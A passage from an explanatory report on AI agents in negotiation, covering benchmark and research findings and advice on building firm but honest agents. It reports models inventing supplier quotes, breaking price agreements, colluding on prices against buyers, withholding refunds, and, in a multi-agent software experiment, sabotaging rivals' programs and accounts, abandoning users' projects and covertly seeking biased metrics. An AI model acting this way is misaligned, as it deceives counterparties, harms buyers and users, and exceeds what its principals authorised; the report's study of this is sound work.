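Only some of this conduct is hard bargaining. A threat to start a price war is hard bargaining if the agent means it. Making up supplier offers is deception, and so is promising to respect a minimum price while already planning to undercut it. Breaking an agreement isn't always deceptive, because an agent may make a promise in good faith and later change its mind. That seems unlikely in Sol's case, since it cut its price so soon. The models' final balances reflect all of this conduct, so we can't tell from them how much any one tactic earned.

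Opus 5 earned its record average balance of $11,182 in the single-player version of the simulation, where it had no rivals whose trust it could lose. Some press coverage has nevertheless linked the record to its conduct towards rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes the figure to a year of competitive operation. The record was only $245 above Opus 4.7's average of $10,937, and Andon Labs gives a margin of more than $1,000 either way for both models. GPT-6 Astra has since raised the record to $15,515.

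TechFeed reports that Sol earned the most in the Arena games, about $7,400, followed by Opus with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. Opus had earned roughly $1,560 more than Sol when each ran a machine alone, but earned about $400 less when they competed. Lost trust may have contributed to Opus falling behind. However, both differences are small given how few games were played, and Kimi, which broke the fewest agreements, earned by far the least.

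### Why breaking an agreement cost so little

Sol's undercutting shows how weak the punishment was. Suppose the three machines sell a total of 30 bottles of water a day and customers always choose the cheapest. At $2.15, each operator sells 10 bottles and makes a profit of $6.50. An operator that drops to $2.14 sells all 30 and makes $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If its rivals match the new price the next day, each operator sells 10 bottles again and makes $6.40. That is only 10 cents a day less than under the agreement, so it would take 127 days to cancel the first day's gain. If the rivals instead cut their prices to $1.50 and kept them there, the operator that broke the agreement would give up $6.50 a day in profit and lose its gain within two days, but each rival would give up the same amount.

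The cheat's partners also could not leave. In the exit calculation, hard bargaining was expensive mainly because a counterparty could leave for good. Kimi could refuse to make any more agreements with Opus, but Opus's machine would still compete for the same tourists from a few steps away. With only two rivals, an agent that wanted a price agreement had no more reliable partner to choose. Because the models used human names, nobody could hold a model's conduct elsewhere against it.

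Customers seem to have had even less influence. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, lists day, season, weather and price as the factors that determine sales. If these are the only factors, failing to pay a refund doesn't reduce later sales. A real operator that ignored complaints might lose those customers or get bad reviews, so the simulation probably makes this kind of misconduct look more profitable than it is.

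The agents also had limited memory. According to the same summary, a model can see about 69,000 tokens of its history, or roughly 50,000 words, and the program automatically removes older text. A model can write notes for itself, but one that doesn't record a rival's broken promise may forget it long before the year ends.

The time limit explains less, because a year leaves plenty of time for punishment and Sol broke the first price agreement immediately. The end date does matter for behavior in December, since the score is the final bank balance and doesn't include reputation.

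Counterparties can punish a lie only if they notice it. Anthropic tested whether AI agents notice lies in its August 2026 review. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, relying only on reports from four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. Nobody had warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Claude Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even when the liar lied often, while the weaker Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A supplier who hears of a cheaper competitor usually has only the buyer's word for it, so even an alert supplier would find it hard to tell if the buyer was lying.

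### Do dishonest models earn more?

In other runs of Vending-Bench, the more honest model sometimes earned less and sometimes earned more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and showed none of the deception that Andon Labs had found in them, but also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8's successor, Fable 5, went back to lying to suppliers about cheaper offers. In an earlier Arena game, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quoted only real prices to its suppliers, refunded every customer with a faulty item and still made more money than Opus 4.7, which invented quotes and paid no refunds.

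Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the newest results, from September. None of the three models colluded with its rivals, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and wrote this down as a policy.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
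|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, and the other two models finished within $200 of each other on average. Opus 5.5 made less money playing alone than Opus 5 had, even though it tried to deceive suppliers. A model's skill at choosing goods and prices may well matter more than its honesty, and comparisons between different models can't separate the two effects.

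The same models might also behave differently in a real business, because they knew they were in a simulation and their instructions emphasised profit. A few days before the July results came out, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a model may be honest in most tests and still lie to win a business game. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that the artificial setting is no reason to dismiss the results, because nobody has shown that models distinguish a game from reality as reliably as people do. Andon Labs treats the runs as individual observations, not as a firm ranking of the models' reliability.

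### Lying in a single negotiation

Vending-Bench mixes lying with many other decisions. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied lying within separate negotiations, none of which could affect a later deal. They had 13 language models negotiate in pairs, using scenarios adapted from business-school courses. Two scenarios, a job offer and a licensing deal, involved several issues, while the third involved only the price of a service. Another language model then read the transcripts, without knowing which models had taken part, and judged whether each side had lied. Zhu, Cui and colleagues checked its judgements against those of other models and of people.

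Across the three scenarios, Grok 4 lied in about 11% of its negotiations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 32%, GPT-5.2 in 34% and Gemini 3 Pro in 40%. Grok 4 still negotiated competitively, so a model didn't have to lie often to do well. All of these models have newer successors, so the figures are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how any company's current products behave.

Models often lied more when they were negotiating only over price. OpenAI's o4-mini-high lied in 6.4% of negotiations over several issues and 46.8% of those over price alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 23.3% to 50.4%. One likely reason is that a party negotiating only over price has little to bargain with except claims about its costs, its deadline or a better quote elsewhere, which the other side can't check. When there are several issues, the parties can make progress by trading concessions.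 In Vending-Bench, models likewise made up quotes while haggling over price.

Lying was associated with a slightly larger share of the surplus. When only one party lied, the liar's share was 3.23 percentage points higher on average. If a surplus of 100 would otherwise have been split evenly, the liar would get about 53.2 and the honest party 46.8. Lying may not have caused the difference, because the models that lied more may also have been better negotiators.

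A language model also gave each party a reputation score based on its conduct. Parties with better scores than their opponents got less of the surplus. An advantage of 0.1 went with a share about 2.3 points smaller, and the models' average scores ranged only from the mid 0.5s to about 0.65. This doesn't show that a good reputation loses money, because the scores describe the impression an agent made in one negotiation and no later counterparty saw them. An agent that concedes a lot will also seem pleasant to deal with, so the concessions that reduced its share may also have raised its score.

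However, an agent that lies often can still be rated highly. GPT-5.2 had one of the two highest reputation scores although it lied in a third of its negotiations. A counterparty that can't check an agent's claims may think equally well of it. If PieArena's agents had been able to look up each other's scores, GPT-5.2 would have started its next negotiation with a better reputation than Grok 3 Mini, which had one of the lowest scores.

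### Aggression and deceit in a game of conquest

To find out how much a tactic helps, researchers have to give the same agents different instructions. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this in a board game modelled on Risk, in which players use troops to conquer territories. Each of the four players has a secret goal of capturing two regions of the map, and the first to succeed wins. Players see only the territories they control or border. On each turn, a player may start one private negotiation of up to eight messages, and may place troops on an opponent's territory to support that opponent. Players can agree to share information, lend troops or leave each other alone, but the rules don't require them to keep their agreements.

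False promises helped Yellow win one game. Yellow formed an alliance with Blue, hiding that their goals conflicted, and another with Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later turned on Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it and renewed the alliance to get Blue's support. On turn 17 Yellow betrayed Blue and won, which ended the game before Blue could retaliate.

O'Neill and colleagues used six models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. They compared agents that had extra instructions with agents that did not, starting both from the same 162 positions. In one version, they prevented the agent from negotiating.

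| Change to the agent | Games won | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| Propose deals that favour itself more | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Seek more support from opponents | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |
| Deal with only one opponent | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 |

The second row is the clearest evidence on hard bargaining in any of these simulations. Agents with this instruction accepted an offer without making a counteroffer in 51.5% of deals, down from 68.5%. Yet they still reached agreement in 95.1% of their negotiations, compared with 93.9% before. In the running example, hard bargaining cut the chance of a deal from 95% to 80%. These agents saw no such drop against opponents who had no instructions to be tough.

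Instructing the agent to deceive raised the share of negotiations in which it sent a deceptive message, as judged from its private reasoning, from 21.1% to 83.0%. The share of agreements it kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2%. But it won only about three more games out of 162 than the aggressive agent, a difference that could easily be chance. On these figures, a principal who wants better terms would have little reason to prefer lying to asking for more.

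This comparison has three limitations. The aggressive agent could still lie, and even agents without extra instructions lied in about a fifth of their negotiations, so its success doesn't show what an honest but demanding agent would achieve. O'Neill and colleagues also tested five changes, which made it more likely that one would appear to work by luck. Finally, only one of the four players had the new instructions. If all four had demanded more, or lied in most of their conversations, agreements might have become rare or worthless.

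The game also rewards betrayal more than most business does, because there is only one winner and nobody carries a grudge into the next game. A supplier and its customer can both profit from a contract and may negotiate another next year. Agents that dealt with only one opponent were closer to that situation. They kept 77.0% of their agreements, up from 70.6%, and O'Neill and colleagues think this may be because repeated contact with the same partner makes agents more reliable. These agents may also have won less often, though that difference was not statistically significant.

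The researchers also had 40 people play the game. People won 41.5% of their games, nearly twice as often as the average AI agent from the same starting positions. They were less willing to lend troops to opponents and made simpler deals. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average AI agent kept 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. They were significantly less reliable only when compared with the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, although *Cooperate to Compete* describes them as significantly less reliable than the AI agents.

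Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7% of its agreements and still won 44.6% of its games. It also deceived its opponents in 31.2% of its negotiations, more often than the average agent. An opponent who judged it only by whether it kept its agreements would have thought it unusually honest.

### When sellers cooperate against buyers

Trust between agents can harm people outside their agreement. If the three vending operators had all kept to Sol's minimum price of $2.15, each would have been a reliable partner, and tourists would have paid 65 cents a bottle above the wholesale price for as long as the agreement lasted. When Sol broke the agreement, prices fell, though by only a cent. Opus's breaches also look less bad for customers where it undercut a minimum price. A count of broken agreements therefore doesn't measure bad conduct without some account of what the agreements were for.

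Anthropic observed how easily such agreements form when it put three to eight agents in a pricing game that economists call Bertrand competition. The agents sold the same goods, had the same wholesale cost, and were each instructed to maximise their own profit. In theory, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost, which benefits buyers. But when the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

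When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Matching prices don't prove collusion, since sellers with identical costs would also charge the same under full competition. The harm to buyers depends on how far the common price stays above cost. Economists have seen similar behavior in simpler programs. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak showed that programs that learn by trial and error how much to produce can end up producing less, and earning more, than they would under competition. Banchio and Skrzypacz found in 2022 that similar programs collude as bidders in auctions, which hurts the seller. The agents of several large retailers could harm small suppliers the same way if they learned not to outbid each other.

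The tendency to collude differs between models and tests. Fable 5 was the only model to start a price agreement when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. In the September games no model colluded, although the same models cheated their suppliers. An agent's honesty towards competitors is therefore a poor guide to how it treats its suppliers.

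Agents that run on the same model may find it especially easy to coordinate, because they tend to reach the same decision independently. The same tendency can make their cooperation fragile. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced everyone's earnings. Buyers might benefit when a cartel collapses this way, but firms that depended on one another's restraint would have no member left to keep the agreement going.

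### Ending a conflict, and who pays for the peace

Anthropic also studied how agents handle a conflict their principals created. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, they typically came to treat one another as saboteurs. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's.

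Newer models more often ended the conflict with a truce. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many successful episodes, the agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions rather than acting out of hostility. They then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

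Mythos 5 behaved less gently than the 98% figure suggests. In some episodes, an agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Showing that it could do this put the agent in a strong negotiating position, so force may have partly shaped the terms of the truce. Anthropic concludes that the more capable models are not simply better at cooperating.

If other companies' agents become this good at making peace, a hard bargainer may face less retaliation. A supplier's agent that attributes an aggressive offer to the buyer's instructions may keep negotiating calmly when a person would take offence. Hard bargaining would then do less harm to the buyer, but it would be no fairer to the supplier, who would still get the worse terms.

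A truce can also harm the agents' own users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version of the software performed best and let the winner take over. The losing agents kept their word and handed over the project, abandoning what their users had asked for, although those users had not agreed to settle the matter by a contest. The agent working in the language Rust had privately looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

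## How to build an agent that is firm and still trusted

The losing Mythos 5 agents kept their word to one another by handing over their users' projects, but in doing so they failed those users. A company that wants counterparties to trust its agent has to avoid this mistake and the opposite one, where the agent wins every deal but drives the supplier away. Whether the agent avoids both depends largely on what the company tells it to maximise.

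### Counting the next deal

An agent that is scored only on the present deal has no reason to care whether the counterparty comes back. The alternative is to have it maximise

present surplus + δ × expected value of future dealings,

where the present surplus is the principal's share of this deal, and the value of future dealings depends on how this deal goes.

In an earlier example, the workshop owner had to name one final price to a buyer whose limit was equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120. Her own limit was 60, and her best price was 90. Now suppose that half her customers come back the next year and that she gains 30 on average from each one who does, but that a buyer who walks away never returns. Closing this sale is worth an extra 15 next year, or 12 today if her δ is 0.8.

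| Final price | Chance of a sale | Average gain now | Average later gain, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 20.0 | 12.0 | 32.0 |
| 84 | 90% | 21.6 | 10.8 | 32.4 |
| 90 | 75% | 22.5 | 9.0 | 31.5 |

Her best price drops to 84, which is still firm enough to lose one buyer in ten. On average, she gives up 0.9 on this sale and gains 1.8 later. In this example, the best price is 90 minus half the discounted value of future dealings, down to a minimum of 80, where every buyer accepts.

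The agent should count only the part of future business that depends on this deal. Suppose a supplier will earn the company 200 over the coming years whether or not it gets a good price today. An agent that treats all 200 as at risk will give away far too much. But if a small supplier has nowhere else to go, its future business is safe however badly the agent treats it, so this rule leads to almost the same demands as a single-deal objective. A company that wants to treat such suppliers better has to give the agent a separate instruction to do so.

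Companies could estimate the value of future dealings from their own records by checking how often counterparties return after a deal and after an impasse, and what the company gains when they do. But an agent may have conceded more to the counterparties it already expected to keep, which would make concessions look more effective than they are. Companies could get a more reliable estimate by varying the final demand at random within a narrow range and comparing return rates and the next year's opening offers, though with annual contracts this would take at least a year.

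The owner loses money whether her estimate is too high or too low. If she puts the discounted future at 20 when it is really zero, she asks 80 and earns 20 on average instead of 22.5. If she puts it at zero when it is really 20, she also loses 2.5. Within this range, doubling the error quadruples the loss, so a rough estimate may be good enough as long as it isn't far off.

Two errors are especially likely to make an agent too soft. One is believing what the counterparty says about future orders. A buyer can hint at a large contract next year without committing to it, so the agent should rely on what similar buyers have ordered. The other is assuming that the agent will bargain harder next year than it does now. The owner expects to gain 30 from a returning customer, but if her agent concedes again next year to protect the year after, she may gain only 20. Today's sale is then worth an extra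 8, not 12, and her best price is 86.

### Being firm without lying

An agent can keep its limit private and still tell the truth if it talks about its decisions. For example, a seller with a limit of 60 that has decided to refuse 80 can truthfully say "I won't accept 80" but not "I would lose money at 80." An agent should call a price final only if it will walk away from anything worse, because a counterparty that gets a better price the next day will doubt any later claim that a price is final.

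Agents seem to lose little by being honest, judging by the small advantages that went with lying in *PieArena* and *Cooperate to Compete*. But neither experiment tested an agent told to demand a lot and never lie, so it remains a reasonable guess that the combination would work.

Giving reasons should help a counterparty tell a firm negotiator from an obstructive one. The beta reputation system in TASMAN penalised new objections made without explanation, but not rejections. A reason can also reveal a possible trade. If a buyer's agent says it can't take delivery this week because the warehouse is full, the supplier may offer a discount for a later date. But a reason can also give away the principal's limit, for instance by mentioning a budget. TASMAN did not test reasons on their own, so its results don't show how much they help.

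When a counterparty behaves badly, the agent's response should be proportionate and easy to reverse. If a supplier adds 5% to an agreed price without explanation, the agent can withdraw a concession of about the same value and restore it once the supplier removes the increase. This advice comes mostly from the prisoner's dilemma, where tit-for-tat does well with mild punishment but can turn a mistake into repeated retaliation. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players makes them take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3.

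Overlooking some defections ends such a feud, but an agent that overlooks too many invites abuse. Suppose it overlooks each one with probability *f*. A patient counterparty that defects once gains 2 in that round. If it then goes back to cooperating, it gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round with probability 1 − *f*. It gains nothing overall by defecting as long as 3(1 − *f*) is at least 2, so the agent can overlook at most one defection in three. If both sides do that, an accidental feud ends after two retaliations on average. Generous programs also earned more than extortionate ones against the German students, which is some evidence that this approach works with people.

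In business, the agent can often ask for an explanation before it punishes anyone. A supplier whose steel has become more expensive can show an invoice, and a company that checks the invoice doesn't have to forgive at random.

Sometimes the agent itself will break an agreement, through an error or because its principal changes the order. Prompt repair could limit the loss of trust, as the beta system's formula illustrates. One bad game after ten good ones lowers a party's trust score from 0.88 to 0.77, and the party then needs 12 good games to recover, which takes 12 years if contracts are annual. If the party makes up for its breach in the same game, and the other side counts this as one good event against one bad one, the score falls only to 0.83 and recovers in eight games.

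These figures follow from the formula and are not evidence of how real suppliers would react. The closest thing to evidence of repair is the truces in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting software projects, but that experiment did not measure whether the agents trusted each other afterwards.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A firm agent also needs to get something in return for its concessions. If the workshop owner agrees to deliver this week, she should ask for a higher price. She can propose this trade only if she knows that the buyer is in a hurry.

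*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps AI agents. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side had its own randomly chosen priorities. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, one agent or both, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. In the table, a score of 0 is no better for the agent than walking away, and 1 is its ideal deal.

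| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better. The seller's result fell by 0.044, which could be chance, but there is no sign that the seller gained from the information.

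The agents understood what they were told. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right in more than 70% of what they wrote about the seller's priorities in their private reasoning. Sellers mostly used their knowledge to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got almost the same price as those who didn't. The final price depended mainly on the first price either side mentioned, and only weakly on how much each side cared about price.

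Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force the agents to trade concessions. Before every offer, each agent had to name something it would give up and something it wanted in return, and combine them in a package. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, though the increase may be due to chance, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. In one negotiation, each side proposed a sensible exchange, but the two packages conflicted.

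A prompt instruction such as "never concede without getting something back" is therefore unlikely to be enough. A company could put the rule into ordinary code instead. Before an offer goes out, a program would score it by the principal's priorities, compare it with the agent's previous offer, and block a further concession until the counterparty has moved too. The program would have to allow the agent a first concession, or two agents with the same rule would deadlock. Cosentino and colleagues did not test such a check. They suggest that agents need to search through possible sequences of offers, or train on whole negotiations instead of single replies.

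### Simulating the counterparty

A method from Google Research searches through sequences of offers. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents repeat the same negotiation many times. In one game, a seller with a cost of 43 met a buyer who could pay up to 63, so they had 20 to divide. In the other, each agent had 25 units of a good that it valued at 0.5 per unit and its counterparty valued at 2.5. If they swapped all their units, each would gain 50.

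In tests by Liu and colleagues, memory alone did not usually make agents better at bargaining. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash haggled over a price 20 times, with a record of earlier results and instructions to learn from them. In most cases they did about as well in the last five rounds as in the first five. The researchers also compared instructions to use seven different tactics, including tit-for-tat, insistence on fairness, begging and insults, and none was best against every opponent.

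They then had the agent test its messages before sending one. At each turn, the agent draws up five strategies and writes a message for each. A second model reads the record of earlier deals, summarizes how the counterparty tends to behave, and plays the counterparty in a simulated continuation of the negotiation. The agent sends the message that led to the best simulated result. The table shows the improvement in the price game over the same models without this method. Liu and colleagues don't give a unit, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing with one another.

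| Model | Improvement as buyer | Improvement as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 | 10.0 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.8 | 14.7 |

With these three models, the method beat the alternatives in 11 of 12 comparisons across the two games, though sometimes by very little. Letting a model think for longer without a simulated opponent did not reliably improve its results and sometimes made them worse. With Gemini, simulating and comparing four messages at each turn took about 11 times as much text as ordinary negotiation, and comparing ten took about 29 times as much, with almost no further improvement.

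The main problem for an agent trying to keep its counterparty is that each simulation ends with the current deal. The agent learns from past deals how far a supplier will give way and uses this to get more out of the next one, but its simulation rates a supplier who plans to pad next year's quote as highly as one who doesn't.

The theory behind the method has the same gap. It comes from fictitious play, in which a player assumes that its opponent will keep behaving as it has on average, and chooses the best response. Over many rounds, a version with some added randomness does almost as well as the best single fixed choice would have done against the moves the opponent actually made. But the opponent may have been reacting to the player. A player that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. No other choice would have earned more against the moves tit-for-tat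 actually made, so by this standard the player did as well as it could. But if it had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the player would have averaged 3.

A designer could fix this by adding the discounted value of future dealings to each simulated result, or by letting the simulation run on into next year's negotiation. The second option soon becomes unreliable. Liu and colleagues prove that errors in predicting the counterparty can add up from one reply to the next. If the predicted probabilities are off by up to 5 percentage points per reply, the simulated result of a ten-message negotiation with five replies can be wrong by up to 25% of the largest possible reward. Over four such negotiations, that limit reaches 100%, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be even roughly right. For later deals, a rough estimate of their value from the company's records is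 probably safer.

Learning about a counterparty can also benefit both sides. In the exchange game, the two agents' total gains were highest when both used the method, presumably because each became better at finding trades the other would accept. But the game had only two goods, so it is still unclear whether simulation would also stop a car seller from giving away the interior and the warranty.

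### What principals tell their agents

Even a well-designed agent takes instructions from people, who may not tell it to bargain as they would themselves. In four experiments, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, found that people acted more fairly when they programmed an agent than when they dealt with the other person directly. The tasks included the ultimatum game, a variant in which the proposer keeps their share even if the other side refuses, and a negotiation.

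One explanation is that people programming an agent have to decide in advance how it should respond to every possible offer, rather than react to a low offer when it arrives. They therefore need a rule that makes sense for all offers, and an even split is an obvious one.

For *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020), Mell, Lucas and colleagues asked people how willing they were to lie, withhold information or manipulate emotions in a negotiation. People endorsed deception more when they thought they were programming an agent than when describing what they would do themselves. The difference was largest among those with little experience, while experienced negotiators were comfortable with such tactics in both cases. Gale Lucas says in USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020) that inexperienced people may feel uneasy about using these techniques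 but "have no problem programming an agent to do that".

Both findings can be true because wanting a fair split is different from wanting to be honest. A principal may tell an agent to settle for half, and also to lie about a rival offer if that helps it get half. So a company can't assume that an agent with moderate demands has been told to be honest.

In their last study, Mell and colleagues let participants choose tactics for an agent that would negotiate for real money. Each participant first negotiated with what seemed to be another person's agent and could then change their own agent's instructions. None of these opponents deceived anybody, but after meeting a tough one, people were much more willing to have their own agent lie and manipulate emotions. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, meeting a fair one made them less willing, and it made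 no difference whether the opponent was nice or nasty.

An agent that bargains hard but honestly may lead its counterparties to send dishonest agents next time. A friendly tone may not prevent this. The study covered only one negotiation and measured what people told their agents to do, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or how much it costs the tough side. A company could test for the effect by checking whether suppliers' claims about their costs become less accurate after a round of hard bargaining.

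The result also suggests that a company should settle its agent's permitted tactics in advance, for all suppliers, and let individual buyers choose only the target, the limit and the tone. A buyer who has just lost an argument with a supplier is in a poor position to decide whether the agent may bluff.

### Who pays for goodwill

A counterparty that knows an agent will concede to protect the relationship has reason to ask for more. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people who learn that language models tend to concede may bargain harder against them. They did not test this, but an earlier design shows how it could happen.

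In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) built an agent to sell a used car at the price that gives both sides the same gain. The seller's limit was $12,500 and the buyer's was $13,500, so the fair price was $13,000. They report that the agent reached more equal deals than the alternatives they tried and that people rated its negotiating more highly.

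The agent couldn't see the buyer's limit, so it had to guess the range of possible prices from the offers so far. This range ran from the buyer's latest offer, or the agent's own limit if that was higher, up to the agent's latest offer, and the agent aimed for the middle. Suppose its limit is $12,500, it has asked for $14,500, and the buyer refuses to go above $12,000. The agent aims for $13,500. If it offers that and the buyer doesn't move, it aims for $13,000, then $12,750, and so on towards its limit. On its last turn, it would accept any price at least $100 above the limit. A buyer who knew this could wait, pay $12,600 and keep $900 of the $1,000 surplus.

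The agent was exploitable because it let the buyer's stubbornness change its idea of what was fair, not because it wanted to be fair. It would have been harder to exploit if it had estimated the buyer's limit from the prices of similar cars and lowered its price only when the buyer raised his offer.

AI agents may also face worse terms before they make any concession. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third, and each group played ten rounds. The screen labelled every opponent as human or AI, but all of them were people.

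In groups that included both players labelled as human and players labelled as AI, those labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. When human-labelled players made their first offer to one opponent of each kind, they offered the one labelled human 3.3 points on average and the one labelled AI 2.4. Players labelled as AI were left out of deals slightly more often, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds. It was also about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, so reminding a supplier that the agent represents someone may not help.

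People made all the decisions in the experiment, so conciliatory behavior by machines can't explain the difference. An agent may have to overcome this disadvantage, at least with American participants recruited online. It will settle for less if it takes low offers as a sign of what the deal is worth, and if it takes them as hostile, it may retaliate against people who would have made the same offer to any AI. It should compare each offer with its principal's limit and alternatives, and politely reject a poor one. Vaccaro and colleagues found with their warm and assertive agents that a friendly manner doesn't require a large concession.

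Not all principals want to give up money for a relationship. Someone selling furniture before moving abroad gains nothing from a buyer's goodwill, so an agent that accepts a lower price to be liked is giving away the seller's money. The agent should therefore ask the principal how likely they are to deal with this counterparty again and how much it may concede for the sake of later deals.

A company can treat that amount as a budget and check what it gets in return. Suppose an agent gives a supplier 3 more than it needed to, next year's deal is worth 30 to the company, and δ is 0.9. The concession pays only if it raises the chance of renewal by at least 3/27, or about 11 percentage points. If the supplier would have renewed anyway and bargains no more gently next year, the company gains nothing from the concession. The agent can also make concessions conditional, for example by offering a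 better price in return for a longer contract.

Many people may want to decide for themselves whether an agent should give up some of a deal's gains for a future benefit. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them during a negotiation and only 19% preferred one that negotiated for them, although delegating produced the largest gains. Those who chose the adviser said they valued staying in control. They hadn't been told how well the AI performed, and more of them might have delegated if they had. An agent could leave its user some control by handling routine offers alone and asking before it gives up more than a set amount for a future benefit.

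When suppliers judge all agents that run on one model together, a customer whose agent makes a concession may also be paying for goodwill toward the model's developer and the developer's other customers. A customer who agreed to spend money on its own relationship with a supplier did not agree to fund the developer's reputation, so the agent's records should show what each concession was for.

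## Contracts, mediators and rules of conduct

A principal that pays for goodwill may not get it. Two firms can rely less on each other's restraint if they change what each gains by bargaining hard. They can sign a contract that makes payments depend on their conduct, or let a third party, called a mediator, bargain for both. Rules of conduct, like those lawyers follow when representing clients, restrict an agent regardless of what its counterparty has agreed to.

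### How a payment changes the best reply

In the running example, each side does better by bargaining hard, whatever the other does, although two fair bargainers earn more than two hard ones.

Now suppose both parties sign a contract under which a party that bargains hard pays the other 10. If both bargain hard, the payments cancel out. The table shows the agent's average earnings.

| Agent's conduct | Counterparty is fair | Counterparty is hard |
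|---|---|---|
| Fair, no contract | 47.5 | 28 |
| Hard, no contract | 52 | 35 |
| Fair, with contract | 47.5 | 38 |
| Hard, with contract | 42 | 35 |

With the contract, fairness is the best reply to both a fair and a hard counterparty, so two selfish parties bargain fairly and neither ever pays. The payment has to be above 4.5 to deter an agent from exploiting a fair counterparty, and above 7 to make fairness the best reply to a hard one. With a payment of 5, both parties bargaining fairly and both bargaining hard would each be a stable outcome.

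These thresholds assume that hard bargainers always pay and fair ones never do. Suppose an auditor identifies a hard bargainer 60% of the time and wrongly blames a fair one 20% of the time. Switching to hard bargaining then raises an agent's expected payment by only 4, less than the 4.5 it gains from a fair counterparty. The payment would have to exceed 17.5 to make fairness the best reply in every case, and a fair party that the auditor wrongly blamed would have to pay that too.

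### How a mediator works

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that makes decisions for any player who delegates to it, under a rule that everyone knows in advance. For the two firms, the rule could be that the mediator bargains fairly if both delegate, and bargains hard on behalf of a firm that delegates alone.

Delegating to the mediator is never worse for a firm than staying out. If its counterparty has delegated, the firm averages 47.5 by delegating too and at most 35 by staying out. If the counterparty stays out, the mediator bargains hard for the firm, as the firm would have done itself, so the firm loses nothing by delegating. Neither firm has to pay the other anything.

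The arrangement depends on the mediator's threat to bargain hard. If the mediator bargained fairly for every client, an outsider could bargain hard and average 52, leaving the client with 28, and firms would have no reason to delegate.

### Testing four arrangements

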